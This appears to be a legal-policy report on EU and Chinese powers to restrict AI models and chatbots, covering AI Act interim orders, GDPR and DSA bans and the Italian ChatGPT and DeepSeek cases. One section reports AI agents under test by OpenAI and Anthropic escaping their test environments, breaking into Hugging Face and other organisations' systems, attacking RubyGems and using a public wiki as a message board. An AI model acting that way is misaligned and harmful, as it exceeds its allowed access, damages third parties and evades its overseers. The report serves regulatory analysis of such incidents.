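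The rest of the regulation offers little support. Its first article describes its subject as evaluations and fining procedures and does not mention interim measures. The recitals explain the rules on access, hearings, files and time limits, but none explains Article 5(3). That omission is awkward for the Commission because EU acts must state the reasons on which they are based.

A further objection is that the legislature must decide the essential elements of a law itself, and this power may be important enough to count as one. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court annulled rules on sea patrols that the Council had adopted without full legislation, partly because they gave border guards powers that could seriously interfere with fundamental rights. Shutting down a company's main product interferes with its freedom to conduct a business, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.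 This is less serious than boarding a ship and detaining the people on it, but it is plainly more than procedural.

Other EU laws expressly allow urgent orders before a case is complete. Under Article 70 of the DSA, the Commission can order interim measures against very large platforms on a prima facie finding of infringement. Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the main regulation on enforcing EU competition law, gives it the same power in cases of cartels and abuses of dominance. Orders under both articles apply for a specified period, which the Commission may renew. The AI Act has no equivalent article for models, though the DSA was already in force when the legislature negotiated the AI Act.

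The 2026 amendments to the AI Act support the same conclusion. They gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, as distinct from models. According to recital 33 of the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, the legislation specifies the "essential elements" of those powers, including fines and periodic penalties, and leaves the Commission to set procedural rules by implementing act, such as those on limitation periods and access to the file. The legislators thus separated powers from procedure in the same summer, and a power to block a product would belong in the legislation.

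#### The Commission's best defence

The Commission could answer that Article 5(3) creates no new power, because Article 93(1)(c) already allows it to have a model taken off the market. On this view, Article 5(3) only describes how the Commission will use that power in an emergency, and protects providers by adding conditions that Article 93 lacks.

This argument is respectable, but it fits the text badly. The regulation does not name Article 93 as a basis, and Article 93 contains no authority to adopt implementing rules. Article 93 also uses the verb "request", while Article 5(3) uses "order". Article 5(2) already confirms that the Commission may use its Article 93 powers before opening proceedings, so Article 5(3) would be largely redundant if it referred to the same powers.

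A second defence comes from competition law. Before 2003, the competition rules did not mention interim measures either, but in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980) the Court held that the Commission could order them because its power to end infringements might otherwise become ineffective. The Commission could claim an implied power under the AI Act for the same reason, and the implementing regulation would then only record a power it already had.

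*Ford v Commission* (1984) limited that precedent four years later. The Court annulled an interim order because it went beyond what the Commission could have required in its final decision. A final decision under Article 101 of the AI Act can impose a fine but cannot remove a model, so an interim removal ordered ahead of a fine would fail that test. An interim removal ordered ahead of an Article 93 withdrawal would be much more likely to pass. Both defences therefore depend on Article 93.

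On balance, an order based on Article 5(3) alone would be vulnerable in court. The Commission would be safer requesting a restriction or withdrawal under Article 93(1)(c) and treating the request as urgent. That route rests on the Act itself. It is also open in Case D under the wider reading of point (c).

The power was already in the draft that the Commission published on 12 March 2026, but early commentary did not discuss its legal basis. The law firm note *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (CMS, 2026) gives it one sentence. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, described it as a way to withdraw a model from the market before a formal finding, and warned that advertising campaigns built on the model could suffer. It also reported a complaint from the business association AI & Partners that providers had no means of contesting the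 terms of access to their models before complying. That complaint was about evaluations, but a similar one would apply to an interim order made without a hearing. The committee of member state representatives approved the final text. This makes a challenge from national governments less likely, but it cannot enlarge the Commission's powers.

### If a provider ignores the order

Breaching an interim order is not among the four grounds for a fine in Article 101. The DSA and Regulation 1/2003 both make it a separate ground, with fines of up to 6% of turnover under the DSA and 10% under Regulation 1/2003.

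Courts read penalty provisions strictly, so a judge is unlikely to add a fifth ground for fines to the existing list. The Commission would therefore have to fit the provider's refusal into one of the four. It could present the order as a measure "requested under Article 93", which is finable, but only if it had accepted that Article 93 was the true source of the order and had met that article's conditions. Or it could fine the provider for the underlying infringement and treat the refusal as making that infringement longer and more serious. But if the full investigation overturned the first impression of a breach, the Commission would have nothing to fine the provider for, even though the provider had defied a binding decision.

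Daily penalties would be a better tool against a company that keeps its model online, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not authorise them. Nor do Articles 10 and 11 of the implementing regulation, which refer several times to "periodic penalty payments" but only set limitation periods for imposing and collecting penalties.

The wording was most likely copied from the DSA, which has almost the same sentences in its articles on limitation periods and does authorise periodic penalties. Other errors suggest hurried drafting. The regulation refers to measures requested under Article 93(3) when they come under Article 93(1), and a rule on objections to experts cites the wrong paragraph.

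### What the provider can do in reply

Most of the rights in the implementing regulation apply to the procedure for fines, so a provider facing an urgent order has to rely mainly on older, more general rules.

| | Proposed fine | Interim order |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the case | Preliminary findings | The exact grounds of the order |
| Time to reply | At least 21 days | At least 10 working days, or none beforehand if urgency makes a hearing impossible |
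| Length of reply | 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence | No limit set |
| Access to the file | On request, after the preliminary findings | No right under the implementing regulation |
| Court review | Legality and the amount of the fine | Legality |

In proceedings that can lead to fines, the March draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, and the final text raised this to 21. A provider can ask for an extension before the deadline passes. Once it has the preliminary findings, it can see the documents they mention, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom the provider names to the Commission can see more of the file without redactions, but they may not show that material to the provider. Any of them who goes to work for the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission promptly.

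The Commission does not disclose its internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities. Anyone who has supplied confidential material has a week to object before the Commission discloses it. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request, invitation to a dialogue or similar step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court.

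A provider can submit reasoned objections to an outside expert in an evaluation, whether or not a fine or an urgent order follows. The Commission must consider whether an expert has shared owners, staff or resources with a provider, and must look at contracts over at least the previous 12 months. It may dismiss the expert if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. The evaluation continues while the Commission considers the objections.

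For urgent orders, the provider's main protection is a single sentence in Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. It applies Article 18 of the EU's general regulation on product inspections, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), to model providers, with the necessary changes. Article 18 requires the authority to state the exact grounds of any measure, send it to the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. The authority must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard before acting.

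If the Commission told a provider on Monday 12 October 2026 that it planned to issue an order, ten full working days would run to the end of Monday 26 October. The order could follow on Tuesday 27 October.

The authority can act without first hearing the company if urgency, based on health, safety or another public interest, makes a prior hearing "not possible". It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Article 18 does not suspend the order in the meantime.

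Every order under Article 5(3) will be urgent by definition, but that does not mean all of them can be made without a hearing. A danger that cannot wait for a six-month investigation may still leave time for a two-day exchange of letters. In April 2024, the Commission told TikTok that it intended to suspend a rewards scheme in the TikTok Lite app under the DSA, and gave the company two days to present its defence. TikTok suspended the scheme itself before the Commission made any order. A court would probably expect a similar short hearing for an AI model unless the Commission could explain why even that was too slow.

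Article 18 applies equally to an urgent request under Article 93, so the Commission can act just as quickly if it chooses the safer legal basis. Article 18 cannot itself be that basis, because it governs how authorities make decisions that they already have the power to make. National inspectors get their power to order withdrawals and recalls from Articles 14 and 16 of the regulation that contains Article 18 (consolidated version, EUR-Lex, 2024), but Article 94 of the AI Act does not extend those articles to models.

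### Review by the EU courts

A provider can ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, to annul an interim order. It has two months from notification, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. It could argue that the Commission lacked the power, breached the right to be heard, misjudged the evidence or acted disproportionately. In the same case, it could also ask the court to disregard Article 5(3) as unlawful, even after the deadline for challenging the implementing regulation directly has passed. For member states, Parliament and the Council, that deadline falls in mid-October 2026. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

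Challenging the order in court does not suspend it. The provider must apply separately for suspension, and the court's president usually decides from written arguments. The provider must show that it has a reasonable legal case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. In extremely urgent cases, the president can provisionally suspend the order before hearing from the Commission.

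The doubts about Article 5(3) would probably satisfy the first condition. Harm is harder to show, because the courts normally treat lost revenue as reparable through a later claim for damages. A start-up with one model might show that the ban would bankrupt it. A large developer would have to argue that customers who moved to a rival during the ban would never return, which is plausible but hard to prove.

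EU courts have suspended some urgent Commission orders and left others in force. In 2001, as an interim measure in a competition case, the Commission ordered IMS Health, a company that sold pharmaceutical sales data, to license its way of organising the data to competitors. The president of the Court of First Instance provisionally suspended the order within about six weeks and later confirmed the suspension, and the Commission eventually withdrew the order. But in 1996 the Court of Justice refused to suspend the Commission's emergency ban on exports of British beef during the BSE crisis. It accepted that the ban could cause great economic harm but gave priority to human health.

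An order against an AI model would resemble the beef ban more closely if the Commission had credible evidence that the model endangered people. If its evidence were weak, or concerned copyright rather than safety, the provider would have a fair chance of getting the order suspended. The ruling on suspension could matter more to both sides than the final judgment, because an annulment case can easily last more than a year and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

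## How the Commission has used its powers since August 2026

In the four months after its powers over general-purpose models became enforceable, the European Commission sent AI companies requests for information. As of early December 2026 it was not publicly known to have gone further, although it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

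### The July intrusions

In mid-July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called the incident the first documented case of its kind. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol. According to the Portuguese news report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026), there were more than 700 agents.

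At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations without authorisation. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, gave the model real internet access in what should have been a simulation. The attacks were fairly simple and exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords.

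Providers' duties had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission's power to enforce them did not begin until days later. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, that Europe had met the Hugging Face intrusion with "silence". In court, a provider could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something it did in July, before the fines applied. That argument would be weaker against failures that continued after 2 August, and it would not stop the Commission from investigating the model or asking for measures against a present risk.

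### The first requests for information

The Commission's first formal action was a round of information requests under Article 91. They were much more likely sent on 24 August than on 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the earlier date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had also reported by 26 August that companies had been sent the requests. The later date was a Saturday. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the confusion.

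In its requests on safety and security, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models how they protect their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models once they are on the market. On copyright and transparency, it asked companies how they comply with EU copyright rules and told them to provide summaries of their training data.

Mondaq reports more than 30 recipients in the copyright group alone, all companies that had neither published a full summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, giving the same figure for both groups combined. His count is safer to rely on because it is first-hand.

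OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the companies that received the first requests, and Regnier would not say whether they were. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies outside the AI Office's informal talks, and the Commission was already in close contact with both developers. But Virkkunen said in October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which suggests that both were included.

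The requests were almost certainly binding, even though Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 of the AI Act, which covers models, does not distinguish between simple and binding requests, so the provider must reply. The Act has separate rules for certain AI systems, under which, Mondaq explains, a company may leave a simple request unanswered and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer.

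### The September statement on recall

More incidents became public in September. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier declined to say when it had arrived. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about this one for weeks. On 11 September researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public repository of software packages.

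At that day's press briefing, a journalist asked whether the AI Act let the Commission respond. Regnier answered that it could evaluate models, demand mitigation and, "in extreme cases and where necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen's headline presents this as a threat, and Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously talked about recall in connection with particular incidents. But Regnier was mostly describing Article 93. He mentioned the milder powers first and did not say that the Commission was considering recalling any particular model. The phrase "in extreme cases" is not in the Act, so it indicates to companies how the Commission intends to use the power but adds no legal condition.

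### Replies, further questions and a planned case

The European Commission says its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI. Virkkunen told the panel that the August questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not verified the report.

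Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in early November that companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was analysing their replies, ECO reported on 9 November. On 6 November the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, she said, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

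In its new questions, the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November, more than four months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

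| Step | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information request | Yes, from late August |
| Qualified alert from the scientific panel | None |
| Evaluation of a model by the AI Office | None |
| Structured dialogue | None; informal talks only |
| Interim measure | None |
| Request for measures under Article 93 | None |
| Proceedings that can lead to a fine | None opened; reportedly planned |
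| Fine | None |

The AI Office could have begun an evaluation or a structured dialogue without announcing it, but the spokesperson's use of the word "only" makes that unlikely for OpenAI and Anthropic.

If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies will probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers these incidents, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this second view, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission would have a stronger case on Sol than on an unreleased model if Sol was already on sale in the Union when the test took place.

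### Staff, experts and access

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Agence Europe had earlier counted 40 of 140 staff working on AI safety. The counts of 36, 38 and 40 are close and probably describe roughly the same group at different times. More than 30 companies are sending replies, so the regulation and compliance team has about one person per company, even without counting its other work.

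According to Soares, the Commission has proposed 38 new posts for the AI Office, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Fortune (2026) instead reported that the Office was adding 38 people. Fortune also mentions a right to interview company staff, but according to Mondaq that right applies to inspections of AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the company that built its underlying model.

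The scientific panel adds expertise but little labour. Its 60 members serve in a personal capacity for two years, and most of them work at universities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a qualified alert needs a simple majority, and the panel can request information from a provider only if a third of its members (20 people) agree. These thresholds are a reasonable safeguard against one member raising an alarm alone, but they make the panel unlikely to prompt action within days.

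The EU's access to models has improved, apparently without the Commission compelling it. Before August, the Commission had to rely on what companies offered. IAPP reported that OpenAI had given it access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos. According to the same report, Regnier said the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its powers began. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nothing suggests that these tests are an evaluation under Article 92.

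API access to a model would let evaluators find out whether it can attack other systems, but not why a company's test environment failed. To learn that, they would need the company's logs and configuration files, and an account from the people who ran the test. The Commission can demand documents, but it depends on the company for information about what happened.

### Early use or dialogue first

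Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups asked the Commission in an open letter to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six-month mark falls in early February 2027. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its small staff on the few developers of the most capable models, and not to neglect biological and loss-of-control risks just because no visible incident had occurred.

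Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent a second letter to the European Council in November, which Uuk summarises. They called for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their own models, since the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

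The Commission has so far preferred to talk first. An official promised a "constructive dialogue" in July, and Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations could follow. This approach makes sense because the Commission was still asking in November how many incidents there had been, so it had little evidence to justify taking a product away from its users. If it issued an order too early and a court overturned it, the power would also be weaker in the next case, and a dispute with Washington would make any mistake more damaging.

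European users would bear much of the burden of a restriction. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but warns that even a restriction could make particular model versions or functions unavailable in the EU, which would disrupt products that use agents the most. He advises companies to write their software so that they can switch models easily, and to rehearse moving to a second supplier or a model they host themselves.

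Withdrawal would also be a poor response to the July incidents. The models attacked other organisations from inside test environments, not while European customers were using them, so taking Sol or Claude off the EU market would not have prevented either intrusion. The Commission would therefore struggle to show that the measure was suitable for its aim. Better containment and monitoring during tests would address the cause, and the Commission could ask for those as mitigation.

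None of this justifies waiting to evaluate the models. Informal contact did not give the Commission a full account of the incidents, and the Commission learned of some from journalists. The AI Office did not have to wait for replies before evaluating a systemic-risk model, so it could have started in August. An evaluation does not deprive European users of anything, and its findings could support a request for mitigation. The best excuse for the delay is that the evaluation unit is small, but that is also a reason to begin with one or two models rather than question more than 30 companies at once.

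## European powers over AI products and personal data

European authorities can take a chatbot offline without issuing any order about the model it runs on. National inspectors and the AI Office can treat the chatbot as an unsafe product under the AI Act. Data protection authorities can forbid its operator from processing personal data, which a chatbot can hardly avoid. If the chatbot is part of a very large online platform, the Commission can also act under the Digital Services Act. These powers have been used more than Article 93 has. For example, an Italian order led OpenAI to close ChatGPT to users in Italy in 2023, before the AI Act became law.

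### Unsafe AI systems

Article 79 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires a national market surveillance authority to evaluate an AI system if the authority has "sufficient reason" to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*, the authority can demand correction, withdrawal or recall only if it finds that the system breaches the Act.

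The authority sets the deadline, which can be up to 15 working days. Before making the demand, it must normally give the operator ten working days to be heard, as the Commission must before it acts against a model. A chatbot could therefore stay online for five weeks after the authority decides to act. In an emergency, the authority can skip the prior hearing and set a much shorter deadline.

If the operator does too little, the authority must prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If there is an objection, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

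Having to find a breach seriously limits authorities, because the Act imposes few duties on an ordinary chatbot. Most of its safety requirements are for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. In 2026 the European Union postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, authorities have to rely mainly on the Act's prohibitions and transparency duties, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

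Article 82 is meant for situations like Case D, in which a product meets every legal duty but is still dangerous. The authority can require the operator to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews what the authority has done. The European Commission's *Article 82* shows that this power covers only high-risk systems. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is very capable, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply before December 2027.

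An authority might instead use the EU's general regulation on product inspections, which also covers AI systems. Article 16 of the consolidated text on EUR-Lex requires action against a product that is liable to compromise its users' health or safety, even if it conforms to the law. Article 19 requires withdrawal or recall if a product presents a serious risk and nothing else would eliminate that risk.

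The provider would reply that this regulation gives way to more specific rules in a product law, such as Article 82. On that view, the legislature chose to cover compliant systems only if they are high-risk. This seems the better argument, though it is untested. Article 16 also refers to danger to users, whereas a chatbot that helps someone attack a hospital's network mostly endangers people who have never used it.

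### Chatbots built on their developer's own model

National authorities cannot use these AI Act powers against most of the best-known chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended in July 2026, the AI Office alone oversees systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. The first group includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. National authorities still oversee a bank's chatbot built on OpenAI's model, because the bank did not develop the model itself.

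There are exceptions for AI in products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and for some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A national authority that suspects a breach by ChatGPT can ask the AI Office to look into it, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

The AI Office has much stronger powers over these products than the Commission has over the models inside them. It can order an immediate withdrawal or recall, have a product made inoperable, or set conditions for its sale. It can enter business premises in the Union and ask staff for explanations. If a risk is serious and no other effective means exist, it can require a website to remove content that refers to the product and, if the site refuses, have internet companies restrict access to it. Under Article 93, the Commission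 can request the withdrawal or recall of a model, but that article gives it no power to enter the provider's premises or act against websites that still offer the model.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores an order. The 2026 amendments cap them at 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover. The provision is badly worded, but it most naturally means 5% of an average day's turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. After roughly seven months, the total would pass €600 million, the most the Commission could fine that company for refusing a request about its model.

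It is less clear how quickly the AI Office can order a withdrawal. The new Article 75c sets out a full procedure of preliminary findings, a formal decision of non-compliance and a reasonable period to comply. Recital 33 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that the Office may not use a general power to get around such limits, but that it may still rely on the corrective measures in the product inspection regulation, which include withdrawal and recall. Article 75c also lists refusal to comply with those measures and refusal to comply with a formal decision as separate grounds for daily penalties. The Office can therefore probably order a withdrawal without completing the full procedure, provided that it respects the company's right to be heard.

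The Commission would need a different case to proceed against the chatbot instead of the model. Weak security for a model's weights breaches the model provider's duty under Article 55, not a duty attached to the chatbot. An order against ChatGPT would also leave the underlying model on sale to other companies.

### Stopping the use of personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives national authorities a simpler way to shut down a chatbot. Article 58(2)(f) allows them to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Processing covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including receiving a question from a user's account and storing the conversation. The authority needs to show only that the operator appears to be using personal data unlawfully, not that the chatbot is dangerous.

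#### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and payment information. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In the announcement reproduced by VareseNews (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting masses of data to train its models. It was also concerned that ChatGPT did not check users' ages.

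According to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter from the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, stayed available there.

Italian rules let the president act alone in an emergency, but such an order lapses unless the full board ratifies it within 30 days. The board ratified this order on 8 April, three days after meeting OpenAI's managers by video. On 11 April it set nine conditions in the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI met the first seven, due by 30 April.

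Those seven conditions required OpenAI to publish a privacy notice and show it to new and existing users. OpenAI had to let people object to the use of their data and get false information about themselves corrected or erased. It could no longer claim that its contract with users justified training on their data, and had to rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead. It also had to ask users in Italy their age. The other two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

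OpenAI restored access on 28 April, 29 days after the order. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) argues that the temporary ban changed the product considerably, even though no lasting fine followed. That seems right, because OpenAI had a popular service to restore and the Garante had told it exactly what to do.

In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign, for failures that included the missing legal basis and the lack of age checks. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante had lost jurisdiction before issuing it.

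The reason was the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date, but the court held that any case still undecided had to move to Ireland. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

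The judgment concerns the fine and does not decide whether the 2023 emergency order was lawful. When Italy issued that order, OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment, so each national authority could act for its own territory. Today Italy would have to leave the case to the Irish authority or use the urgency procedure in Article 66.

#### The urgency procedure

Under Article 66 of the GDPR, an authority that does not lead a case can still adopt provisional measures immediately. It must show exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's rights and freedoms. The measures apply only on its own territory and last up to three months. If the authority wants permanent measures, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an urgent binding decision. The Board then has two weeks to decide.

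Norway used this procedure against Meta in 2023. Its data protection authority banned the company's behavioural advertising for three months, then obtained a decision from the Board that led to a ban across the European Economic Area. The case did not involve chatbots, but it shows that one country's temporary order can lead to a much wider one.

The Irish authority can instead go to court against companies for which it is the lead regulator. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. Grok stayed online because the dispute was about its training data.

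#### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores the next day. The companies told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. By then, users had downloaded the chatbot millions of times within a few days (Garante Privacy, 2026).

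No settlement like the one with OpenAI followed. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum said the ban was still in force and attributed it to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. The dispute does not appear to have led to a court judgment.

DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so people in Italy could still run it on their own computers or use it through another company, as in Case B. The Garante's order covered how DeepSeek's two companies handled personal data, and someone who runs a downloaded copy at home sends them none.

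### Grok and the Digital Services Act

Around the start of 2026, users of X found that Grok would alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them look undressed. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. A week later, X announced limits on editing such images. The Commission still opened formal proceedings on 26 January.

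The case concerns X's duties as a very large platform. The DSA requires such platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content, and to carry out a specific assessment before adding a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did this before adding Grok's features to its service. It does not have to prove that the underlying model is unlawful.

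While the case is open, the Commission can order interim measures if X appears to have broken the DSA and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to the service's users. It could, for example, make X switch off image editing in the EU. It said in January that it might order such measures if X did not make meaningful changes. When it opened the case, the Commission had made no finding against X and had not ordered interim measures.

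The DSA sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. The Commission opened its earlier proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued the first fine in them, of €120 million, two years later. It can seek a temporary block on the whole platform only after exhausting its other powers. It would then have to ask the Irish regulator to seek an order from an Irish court, on the grounds that the infringement caused serious harm and involved a crime threatening people's lives or safety. Some Asian governments blocked Grok directly that same month.

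The AI Act now offers a more direct route for similar cases. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed to produce such material, as well as systems where it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it.

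Grok falls under the AI Office both as a chatbot built on its developer's own model and as part of a very large platform. If X's safeguards failed again after that date, the AI Office could order the feature or the whole chatbot off the market. But under recital 32 of the amending regulation, the assessment of systems on very large platforms starts with the DSA's risk assessments. The recital also prevents the Commission from using information gathered under either the DSA or the AI Act to enforce the other unless the company agrees.

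### Which powers can reach a dangerous capability

Suppose a chatbot gives its users real help in breaking into hospital networks. The table shows whether each power could stop it.

| Power | Who decides | Main trigger | Could it stop this chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authority, or the AI Office for a developer's own chatbot | A risk, then a breach of the Act | Only if the chatbot also breaches a duty |
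| AI Act, Article 82 | As for Article 79 | A risk despite compliance | Only if it is high-risk, and not before December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 58 | Data protection authority | Unlawful use of personal data | Only by coincidence |
| GDPR, Article 66 | An authority that does not lead the case | Urgent need to protect people whose data is at stake | Only by coincidence, for up to three months |
| DSA, interim measures | Commission | Apparent breach and urgent risk to users | Possibly, if it is part of a very large platform or search engine |

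The DSA is usually associated with illegal content, but it could also apply to some dangerous AI products because the systemic risks that very large platforms must reduce include harm to public security and public health. X could breach that duty by adding a chatbot that has dangerous cyber capabilities without adequate safeguards. These rules would not cover the same chatbot in a separate app unless the Commission had designated that service as very large.

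The GDPR is the fastest of these laws in practice but the least suited to the problem. An authority that used it to block a chatbot over fears of cyberattacks could be challenged for misusing its powers. The authority might find a genuine privacy breach and block the chatbot for that instead, but the company could then restore the service by fixing the breach. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy by meeting conditions on privacy notices, users' right to object, the legal basis for processing data, and users' ages, none of which limited what the model could do.

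## China's power to suspend a generative AI service

Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service if the company breaks the rules and the breach is serious or the company refuses to correct it. This power comes from Article 21 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The power covers the running service but not the model itself. Other Chinese laws allow harsher sanctions, up to closing a website and revoking a company's business licence. Nearly all of these sanctions depend on a breach of duty. These duties mostly concern content, personal data and network security, and few relate to how capable a model is.

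### Who issued the Measures and whom they bind

The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) jointly with the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Article 21 leaves penalties to the "relevant" departments, so the police or the broadcasting regulator could also act within their fields.

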